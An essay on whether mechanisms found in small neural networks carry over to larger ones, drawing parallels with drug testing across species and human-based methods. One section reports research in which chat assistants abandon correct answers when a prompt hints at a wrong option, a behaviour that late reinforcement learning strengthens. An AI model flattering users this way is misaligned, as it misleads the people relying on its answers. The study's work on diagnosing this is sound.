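In *Tensor Programs V*, researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. Some settings did not carry over, including those that stop a network from memorising its training data.

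These rules matter for interpretability because a difference between a small and a large network may come from their settings rather than their size. Yang and Hu proved that an infinitely wide network trained under the standard rules either becomes unstable or doesn't learn features. Someone who compared networks of different widths under those rules could wrongly conclude that large networks don't learn features, much as a badly chosen dose can make an effective drug look ineffective in one species.

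### Why the settings carry over

Recent work has confirmed that μP is useful but cast doubt on its inventors' explanation of why it works. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured how closely weight changes matched the inputs during language model training. The match that the theory assumes lasted only briefly. For the rest of training, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, kept narrow and wide networks changing at similar rates. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start.

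Kalra and Barkeshli found a different explanation. They identified four differences between μP and the standard rules and trained networks with all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from its faster learning rate for the embedding.

Like Mahmood's rule of exponents for drugs, μP can therefore work for reasons other than those in its derivation. It has a much better record than Mahmood's rule, with tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). But success at the sizes tested doesn't guarantee success at larger ones. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) describes a constructed task on which the best learning rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks. Most large models also have more layers and train for longer than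 small ones. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks, and *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls longer training a major challenge.

### What narrow and wide networks have in common

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that share their best settings also learn similar things. They used μP to train networks that differed only in width. Above a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss throughout training, made nearly the same predictions on individual examples, and represented the examples in similar ways. In transformers, the attention weights also became similar.

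The width the networks needed depended on the task. A width of 128 was enough for a set of five million small images, but a harder set of photographs required about 512, and one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles required about 4,000. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, much narrower than the 4,000 needed for the Wikipedia articles.

On the two harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, with the narrowest falling behind soonest. Part of the gap came from random variation in the initial weights, which the researchers could remove by averaging the outputs of several narrow networks. But the averaged networks still did worse than a single wide one. Repeating an experiment on additional narrow networks would therefore not correct for their size, just as using more mice doesn't remove a difference between mice and people.

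After a fixed amount of training, the loss on these two tasks followed power laws in width with an R² above 0.99. The exponents differed between the tasks, and neither was close to the value of 1 that the standard theory predicts. A researcher can't assume that an exponent from one task applies to another, just as a drug developer can't assume that a new drug's clearance scales with the average exponent.

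Ghosh and colleagues later found a pattern that may explain why narrow networks predict some properties of wider ones well and others poorly. They divided each training step into the few directions that reduced the loss most and all the rest. In small Llama-style models, the main directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed almost the same amount at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. In a similar experiment on images, the part that was stable across widths corresponded to easy examples, while the part that grew with width corresponded to hard ones. If language models follow the same pattern, small models are least informative about the hard cases that people use large models for.

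Vyas and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain how induction heads emerge, but they did not trace any circuits.

### Whether the same data help small and large models

Developers often use small models to decide which data to train a large one on. This requires predictive validity, meaning that data that improve the small model should also improve the large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten data sets, such as Wikipedia, and measured each model's loss on six tests.

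Data sets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, although training the small one took 175 times less computation. On some multiple-choice tests, small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large model. A test that counts only right answers can therefore make an informative small model look uninformative.

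The agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, particularly for the 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less computation than the largest. Small and large models responded alike to the choice of data on most individual examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but their responses were less alike on examples from SQuAD.

Six of the ten data sets came from a single source each, and data sets that differ this much may be easier to rank than the more similar ones developers must choose between. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, found that the correlation between small and large models' data rankings was only modest, below 0.75, at standard learning rates. It rose above 0.92 when the small models were trained at much lower learning rates. The researchers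 could therefore remove much of the disagreement by changing how they trained the small models, without making them larger.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the data work the same way at both sizes. For example, adding encyclopedia articles might improve a small model's answers by teaching it what kind of word usually follows a question, but improve a large model's answers by teaching it the facts.

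### Comparing models at the same stage

Researchers comparing networks of different sizes need a counterpart to physiological time. After the same number of training steps, a large model has usually learned more than a small one, so a difference between them may only mean that the large one is further along in learning. Researchers can instead compare the two at checkpoints where they have the same loss.

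In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared models of different sizes at the same loss, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They stated the loss as perplexity, or e^loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Regardless of size, models with the same perplexity made similar predictions, and perplexity predicted how well the models did on 74 multiple-choice tasks.

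Larger models went through the same stages as smaller ones and then continued further. As training went on, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting some tokens, while larger models got worse at first and then improved. Anyone who had studied only the smaller model would have wrongly expected the larger ones to keep getting worse at these tokens.

Xia and colleagues also looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. Large models were better at predicting even random tokens and false statements, so the researchers generated text from the difference between a small and a large model's probabilities, which worked. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". All the models got better at predicting such text early in training. The smallest never got past this stage, while the larger ones later assigned the text low probability.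 Perplexity on ordinary text was a less reliable guide to how the models behaved on this generated text.

A second way to match stages is to measure how much of its planned training each model has completed. Vyas and colleagues compared widths after a fixed amount of training, but developers usually train larger models for longer. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave each size the amount of training that makes the best use of computation, then divided each model's loss above the floor by its final value. The curves for transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters became almost identical, much as the drug concentration curves of four species do in physiological time.

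A simplified case shows why. Suppose the loss above the floor is 1/t + 1/p, where t is the length of training and p is the model's size, and the best training length equals the size. A model of size 10 has a loss above the floor of 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.3 halfway through training and 0.2 at the end. A model of size 100 has 0.03 and 0.02. Both are at 1.5 times their final value at the halfway point, and their ratios also match at every other fraction of training because size cancels out.

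The curves separated when Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width or trained the larger models for too long. If one size in a family departs from the shared curve, researchers should therefore check its training settings before looking for a new mechanism. *Abra* (2026) reports that curves also match in image-generation models.

Matching models by loss has two limits. First, networks with the same loss can use different algorithms, and networks that learn modular addition may be an example. Second, once a large model's loss falls below the lowest loss a small model reaches, the small model has no corresponding stage. Much of what makes a frontier model worth studying probably develops after that point.

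### Three kinds of change

A mechanism can change with model size in three ways, each with a parallel in the body. The examples in the middle row are hypothetical.

| Change | In a network | In the body |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism, different quantities | Previous-token heads form slightly earlier and attend more strongly to the preceding token | The kidneys filter a drug in every species, but at different rates |
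| Same function, spread over more parts | Four heads share the copying that one head did alone | Several enzymes break down a drug that a single enzyme handles in rats |
| New mechanism | Some heads copy whole concepts, which the two-layer toy model can't do | A human transporter carries fialuridine into mitochondria |

When a quantity changes with model size, a fitted curve can be used to predict its value in larger networks, because the measurement means the same thing at every size. The prediction may still be wrong if the trend changes beyond the range of the data.

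A trend across model sizes can fit the data well and still mislead researchers if larger models spread a function over more parts. Suppose a researcher disables the strongest copying head in three models of increasing size, and copying accuracy falls by 80, 40 and 20 percentage points. Extending the trend gives a drop of 10 points at the next size, which may well be correct. But the trend wouldn't show that larger models depend less on copying heads. If the three models have one, two and four equally important heads, disabling all of them would lower accuracy by 80 points in each model. The researcher could run that test only after finding every copying head in each model, including any backup heads.

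Researchers cannot predict a mechanism that appears only in larger models by fitting a curve to results from smaller ones. The mechanism's measured effect is zero in every model that lacks it, so a curve fitted to those measurements predicts zero for larger models too. More often, nobody measures the effect, because nobody yet knows that the mechanism exists. Once it has appeared at several sizes, researchers can fit a curve to its further growth.

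The loss can fall along the same smooth curve in all three cases, so researchers have to examine the mechanism itself in models of several sizes to find out which kind of change occurred.

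## Testing circuits across model sizes and training checkpoints

A large model has so many attention heads that anyone who goes looking for a match to a small model's circuit will usually find something. A fair test therefore starts with a prediction:

1. Find a circuit in one model and work out what each part does.
2. Write down what should appear in the other models: which kinds of head, roughly how deep in the network, after how much training, and what disabling them should do. Decide which results would count as a failure.
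3. Score every head in each of the other models for the predicted behaviour.
4. Disable the heads that score highest, at every size and checkpoint, and compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

The last step has to use the same method on every model and checkpoint. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of disabling each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The correct way removes a head's output before the layer mixes the heads together, and the naive way removes part of the result afterwards. The effects measured with the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057). If one team used the correct method on a small model and another used the naive one on a large model, they could report different circuits even if the models worked identically.

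### Function, parts and size

A prediction about a circuit can be right about its function but wrong about which attention heads it contains or how many. If the larger model has heads that do the same jobs, and disabling them has the predicted effect, the explanation of how the smaller model does the task also applies to the larger one. If the heads are also in the same places, researchers can find them without a search. The number of heads mainly affects how much work it takes to explain a large model.

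Some tests mix these up. Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, a protocol for comparing GPT-2 small, medium and large, sensibly matches heads by their role and relative depth. It then calculates

overlap = matched heads ÷ all heads in the larger model's circuit

and treats more than 70% as a sign of a genuine algorithm and less than 30% as a likely artefact of model size. Suppose the small circuit has 20 heads, the large one has 80, and every head in the small circuit has one counterpart in the large one. The overlap is only 25%, so the circuit fails, although everything found in the small model is also in the large one.

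Circuits with different parts don't necessarily use different mechanisms either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an automated method to extract 75 circuits that copy a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data, and ran each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the same extraction. But circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to keep at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The method could also detect real differences in function, which it found between circuits in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two different rules.

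Two models of different sizes may therefore have circuits with few parts in common and still do the task in the same way. To find out how much of the difference comes from size, researchers first need to know how much two circuits extracted from the same model differ.

### Four tasks in the Pythia models

The most thorough test of this kind comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training, using up to 154 checkpoints per model, on four tasks:

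- supplying the missing name in sentences about Mary and John (indirect object identification)
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject.

They measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and extracted circuits from those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. Each circuit was the smallest they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

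The models generally learned each task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size, and the relevant heads appeared at about the same time. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion. On the names task, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the models in between.

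Individual heads often changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while other heads began doing so in its place. Late in training, a head in layer 5 stopped predicting the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", just as a head in layer 11 became better at it. A researcher who identified the layer 4 head at 20 billion tokens and disabled it at 40 billion might wrongly conclude that the circuit had disappeared.

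To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues traced the names circuit with path patching, which alters one head's output and lets the change reach only chosen later parts. At each checkpoint they measured how much of the effect on a given step came from the expected kind of head:

share = effect of altering the expected heads ÷ effect of altering every part that could influence that step

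The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed steady even as individual heads started and stopped contributing, and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the same kinds of head are mainly responsible for the behavior at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But with a share of 50%, a second mechanism could also contribute, and the researchers traced the algorithm this closely for only one of the four tasks.

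Even on this task, the models differed. The 160-million-parameter model did not use the duplicate-token heads that the larger models used. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, never learned the task.

Circuits tended to have more parts in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for the names task and the "is" or "are" task, and 0.6 for the pronouns task. Pythia has only six sizes in this range. With so few points, a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance, so only the result for years is convincing by itself.

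Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found no such growth for induction. In models with 51 million to 1 billion active parameters, disabling a few heads removed the ability, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not. But the count depends on how strongly a head must attend to the right token to qualify. Under different thresholds, the induction circuit of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has three, six or eleven heads. The billion-parameter models also scored only 1 to 5% on the test before any heads were disabled, so they had little performance to lose. The positions of the heads were again unpredictable. Six copies of the 51-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds all used different heads, as one might expect from Trott's experiment.

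The similar timing in Pythia may have a simple explanation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads form:

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of text sequences in each training step and C is the length of each sequence. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, but doubling B raises the number of tokens needed for these heads to form by 55%. All the Pythia models train on the same number of tokens per step, so they should form the heads at about the same time. A frontier model trained with much larger steps should form them later, so Pythia's figure of 2 billion tokens would be too low for it.

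### Repairing GPT-2 medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the names circuit from GPT-2 small to predict and correct mistakes made by GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters. They first found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium. They then gave that model a different task, in which the prompt lists three objects of different colours and the model must give the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

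Of the 32 heads that mattered most to either task, 25 mattered to both. In the names task, inhibition heads steered the mover heads away from the wrong name. In the colours task, the inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they attended to all the colours, including the right one. If they worked as they did in the names task, making them attend only to the wrong colours should turn the mover heads away from those colours.

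Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as predicted. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. This figure is more informative because the negative mover head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so changing it would help even if the rest of the circuit were wrong.

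The repair wouldn't work on a question whose answer nobody knew, because the researchers had to specify for the heads which colours were wrong. It is still a strong test of the mechanism, which predicted both the improvement and how it came about.

The role of the negative heads did not carry over from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names and work against the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, the corresponding head attends only to the repeated name and contributes more to the right answer than any other head. Similar heads also help in Pythia. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 small would have expected disabling this head in GPT-2 medium to improve the model's answers, but disabling it makes them worse.

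The overlap between the two tasks also shrank as the models grew. The tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads still moved or suppressed words. The finding that a model uses the same heads for two tasks may therefore hold only for the smaller models, even if the kinds of head stay the same.

### Small models that can't do the task

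*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the answer is C. In GPT-2 medium, early layers favour B because they repeat the first premise. A head in a middle layer then suppresses B, which has appeared twice, and later heads move C to the end of the sentence. The model reaches the right answer by correcting a mistake rather than applying a rule of logic.

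The researchers then looked for this mechanism in other models. Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters showed erratic patterns. Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion, showed patterns similar to those in GPT-2 medium. Two Qwen models also suppressed B, but at the end of the sentence instead of at the position of C.

The accuracy figures complicate the conclusion that the mechanism appears somewhere between 160 and 410 million parameters. The test measures only whether a model prefers C to B, so guessing would be right half the time. The two smallest models scored 19% and 0%, which suggests that they had learned to repeat the first premise and little else. The 410-million-parameter model scored 99%, but the 1-billion-parameter model scored only 30% despite its similar internal pattern, so a matching pattern doesn't guarantee that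 the mechanism is strong enough to determine the answer.

The smallest models are also a poor place to look for a circuit if they can't do the task. Drug researchers have a similar problem when an animal can't get the disease, because its failure to respond to a drug doesn't show whether the drug works against the disease.

### Differences between model families

In Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, the comparison is between three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, the most damaging first, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage:

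| Model | Missing names | Repeated tokens | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Can't do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Family predicts these counts far better than size does. Qwen2.5-7B needs fewer heads for every task than the much smaller Pythia-1.4B.

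Within Qwen2.5, recall of facts also changed sharply with model size. Disabling attention in the first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition, in which recall collapses to a single bottleneck above a critical size. However, the paper's text gives eight heads for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, while its table gives one. Recall became concentrated in one head if the text is right, but if the table is right, the smallest model already had a bottleneck, which only moved from layer 4 to the first layer. The comparison also includes no model between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't show how sudden the change was.

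The comparison between families is uneven because disabling one shared head in Qwen2.5 affects the six or seven query heads that depend on it, while disabling a head in Pythia affects only that head. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the bottleneck for names is also in the first layer, so this layer may do something that every task needs, like the MLPs that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for all six of their tasks. Venkatesh found that disabling a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but this doesn't rule out a general role for the first layer.

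Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data, tokens and training methods. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, someone would have to train matched models with and without it.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that explanation. It tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which every model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 produced a signal that separated "yes" questions from "no" questions. The signal was not visible in that layer's input, and adding more or less of it often reversed the answer. The three other Qwen models, with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters, also had one or two such heads.

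In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, no small group of heads stood out clearly. The signal was already visible two layers before the most influential head in Llama and several layers before it in Gemma. Both models use grouped-query attention, so sharing keys and values isn't enough to concentrate a circuit in a few heads.

These differences may not all come from the model family. The Llama and Gemma models were larger than the Qwen ones and had been trained to follow instructions. Bhardia and colleagues also looked for the signal only in the two directions along which the activations varied most, so they could have missed an early signal in Qwen if it lay in a weaker direction. Still, the same method gave very different results on six models that behave almost identically on a simple task. Someone who tested only Qwen could have found the same circuit in all four sizes and wrongly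 assumed that Llama and Gemma used it too.

### Leaving out the largest model

A trend that fits the models already studied may not hold for larger ones. Researchers can test this by fitting the trend to the smaller models and comparing its prediction for the largest model with the measured value. The same test works for a line fitted to four animals, where the dog can be left out and its value predicted from the other three.

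Venkatesh's counts are suitable for a worked example. For facts known to the whole Pythia family, the number of heads fell from 135 at 160 million parameters to 50 at 1.4 billion. A power law through these two points has the exponent

b = log(50 ÷ 135) ÷ log(1.4 ÷ 0.16) = −0.46

and predicts, for 6.9 billion parameters,

50 × (6.9 ÷ 1.4)^(−0.46) = 24 heads

The measured number was 93. The same calculation for three other series gives:

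| Series | Smallest model | Middle model | Predicted for the largest | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, facts known to the whole family | 135 | 50 | 24 | 93 |
| Pythia, facts each model knows | 135 | 36 | 14 | 4 |
| Pythia, missing names | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, repeated tokens | 2 | 6 | 28 | 6 |

Every prediction is wrong by a factor of about three to five. Assuming that the largest model would match the middle one would have been more accurate in three of the four cases. A trend is useful only if it predicts better than a simple guess like this.

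The two rows about facts use the same three models and the same method, but their predictions err in opposite directions because the questions differ. The first row uses 84 facts that all three models knew, while the second uses every fact each model could answer, 91 for the smallest and 357 for the largest. A researcher who chose between these sets after seeing the results could report that circuits become either more spread out or more concentrated beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

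Two points are also too few to fit a trend, because a line always passes through both and so doesn't show how much the counts vary from one model to the next. Pythia has eight sizes between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, so a researcher could fit a trend to the six smallest and test it on the two largest. Leaving out a size in the middle is an easier test, because it doesn't require the trend to continue beyond the data.

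The same test works for predictions that aren't numbers. Someone could predict from the smaller models that the largest will have name-mover heads and that disabling them will remove most of its preference for the right name. This tests a claim about mechanism better than a count of heads does.

### Beyond the model-size suites

The range of sizes is still small. The largest model from which Tigges and colleagues extracted circuits has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, but a model with a trillion parameters would be over 350 times as large as their largest. Researchers have occasionally tested single large models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in an earlier study, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of research on attention, still describes the reliability of automated circuit discovery at frontier scale as an open question.

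The tasks are a more serious limit, because comparing a circuit at every size requires a task that even the smallest model can do. Tigges and colleagues found that nearly all their models ended up equally good at the four tasks, so they were testing whether mechanisms stay the same on tasks where greater size brings no benefit. They acknowledge that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, may show different trends. Most reasons for studying a frontier model involve these harder tasks.

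Comparing model families instead of sizes covers a wider range of models, but their design and training data also differ. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a companion to Xu's paper, found that billion-parameter models from different families solve the same tasks with different circuits. If this also holds for models above 70 billion parameters, researchers would have to analyse each frontier model separately, though some regularities might hold across all models of one general design.

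Pythia models have only been pretrained, whereas developers of frontier models also train them extensively with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily replace the original circuits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that it preserved 15.8 percentage points more of a model's original circuit than training on examples did. It can also add to the original circuits. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found new attention heads at work in models trained to reason, although reinforcement learning produced fewer of them than training on examples did and scattered them more widely across the layers.

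In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one circuit through the later stages of training. They studied questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt hints at a wrong option, for example with "I think the answer is B." In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was spread over more heads.

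The heads were already there after pretraining. When the researchers copied the pretrained model's weights for these heads into the finished assistant, it gave in to hints about as often as before, so later training had not built the behaviour into the weights they copied. Later training as a whole did not usually strengthen the behaviour either. When the researchers asked the questions in plain text instead of a chat format, four of six assistants gave in less often than their pretrained versions, and only one gave in more often. But the final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons with the stage just before it. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers exchanged the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage. For hints that suggested an answer, the exchange moved each version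 61 to 73% of the way towards the other's behaviour.

Studying only the pretrained model would have revealed the right heads, but not how strongly hints would affect the finished model. Hints had clearly different effects on two assistants that different developers had built from the same Llama model. Gupta and colleagues set criteria for success in advance and report that the results failed several of them. For instance, swapping some random sets of layers in one model had about as much effect as swapping the chosen six, apparently because the random sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. New random sets without that layer had little effect.

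They also tested behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model, where the final stage made no difference to the effect of hints. But that stage had changed the model's weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter version, so the result is weak evidence of what longer reinforcement learning would do at that size.

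## Studying humans and frontier models directly

Researchers who don't trust findings from animals or small networks can study the target itself, or something closer to it. In medicine, this means working with human cells, volunteers and patients' genes. In AI, it means analysing the large model.

### Human cells and organ chips

A layer of human cells in a dish can show whether a chemical irritates the skin. The effects of most drugs are harder to test this way, because they depend on blood flow and on several kinds of cell acting together.

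Organoids are small balls of tissue that grow from human stem cells and arrange themselves somewhat like an organ. Ingber (2020), in *Is it Time for Reviewer 3 to Request Human Organ Chip Experiments*, points out that they lack blood flow, circulating immune cells and movement. An organ chip adds some of these. The chip is a piece of clear, flexible plastic about the size of a memory stick, with two channels separated by a porous membrane. Organ cells grow on one side and blood vessel cells on the other, and fluid or blood flows past them. In a lung chip, suction stretches the membrane to imitate breathing.

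Interleukin-2, a cancer drug, can make fluid collect in patients' lungs. It did the same in a lung chip, at a similar dose and over a similar time. The leak required the chip's breathing movements but not immune cells. Ingber is an enthusiast for chips and works at the institute that spun off Emulate, a company that makes them.

*Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (Soheili, Gilzad Kohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a blinded test of a liver chip on 27 compounds. The chip detected 87% of the drugs that injure human livers, while animals and older cell tests typically detect 50 to 70%. It flagged no harmless drugs, but 27 compounds are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if 13 of them were harmless, a chip that wrongly flagged 20% of harmless drugs would still clear all 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

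### Very small doses in volunteers

Developers can also give volunteers a microdose, which is at most a hundredth of the dose they expect to have an effect, and normally no more than 100 micrograms. They then measure the drug in the blood. If they expect 5 mg to have an effect, they can give 50 micrograms and multiply the measured exposure by 100 to estimate exposure at 5 mg. This estimate is based on a measurement in humans instead of a line fitted to four animal species.

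Results from a very small dose can't be scaled up in proportion for drugs like phenytoin, which saturate the enzymes that break them down. A dose too small to have an effect also can't show whether the drug works or what harm it does. And developers usually rely on animal data to estimate which dose would have an effect.

### Human genetic evidence

Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein less active. If they get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein may help prevent that disease. For example, people with inactive copies of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and less heart disease, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein also lower cholesterol.

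*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared drug programmes with and without genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. Programmes with this evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene. If 9% of unsupported programmes succeeded, about 23% of supported ones would, so most would still fail. The advantage was greatest in phases 2 and 3, where trials test whether a drug works.

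Drugs in both groups would normally have been through animal tests. The 2.6 figure therefore shows roughly what genetic evidence adds to animal evidence, but it provides little evidence about how developers would do if they replaced animal tests with genetics.

Most of the genetic links were also found after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that it is unclear how much developers would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets from the start. For single-gene diseases, though, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that genetic evidence also predicted later successes.

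Genetic evidence is much better at identifying promising drugs among those already in trials than at picking new targets from the genome. Minikel and colleagues illustrate this with type 2 diabetes:

| Evidence linking genes to type 2 diabetes | Genes | Targets of marketed drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-gene disease | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Large genome comparisons before 2020 | 217 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Further genes from comparisons since 2020 | 645 | 2 (0.3%) |

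### The FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, drugs made of identical antibodies that bind to one particular protein. In *A Shift from Animal Testing*, Ford reports that the agency wanted animal safety studies to become the exception within three to five years, but doubts this is feasible.

The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reviews the first year. A typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys or other primates, which cost up to $50,000 each. Under draft guidance from December 2025, developers can skip the usual six-month primate study if they run a three-month one and assess the other evidence. By April 2026, a liver chip was in the final stages of formal qualification. Validated alternatives to animal tests existed for skin allergies and mutation-causing impurities,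 but not for harm to a fetus or harm from long-term use.

On 21 September 2026 the FDA replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations to match a 2022 law. The change does not ban animal studies or alter the standard of evidence. Congress has been considering a bill that would require the agency to issue a rule on nonclinical testing. The Senate passed its version in December 2025, and the U.S. House of Representatives passed its own, the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), in July. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can become law. Outside experts told Fierce Biotech in April that animals were still a long way from being meaningfully removed from drug development.

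### Whether human-based tests predict better

Findings from an organ chip, like those from an animal, still have to be carried over to patients, so researchers must show that results in the chip match results in patients. Sueur, who favours replacing animals, reports the objection that the alternatives have not been validated for every purpose.

Comparing the new tests with animals won't show whether they predict human responses. According to Ford, drug companies often use chips alongside animals, and Emulate checks its chips against data from monkeys. Agreement with monkeys is reassuring only where monkeys respond as humans do. A chip that always matched monkeys would have passed TGN1412 as safe, although the antibody nearly killed six volunteers.

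The FDA uses TGN1412 to argue for human-based tests, and says tests with human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But the title of the 2015 paper it cites for the case calls whole-blood tests "poorly predictive" of this reaction. Tests that use human cells can evidently differ a great deal in how well they predict human reactions.

In March 2026 the FDA proposed four principles for judging new methods. Developers should define what a method is for, show that it is relevant to human biology, describe it technically and show that it is fit for its purpose. In the FDA's summary, none of the principles explicitly requires a count of how often the method's predictions came true in patients.

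Ford notes that nobody fully validated mice or macaques before they became standard either. This is a good reply to anyone who holds only the new methods to a high standard, but it gives no reason to trust an untested chip.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied methods developed on small networks to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examined how the model answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it.

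Of the Chinchilla models, only the largest answered multiple-choice questions well enough for researchers to study how it did so. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 68% for the largest. Even when a question just asked which option matched a given word, the smaller versions did no better than chance.

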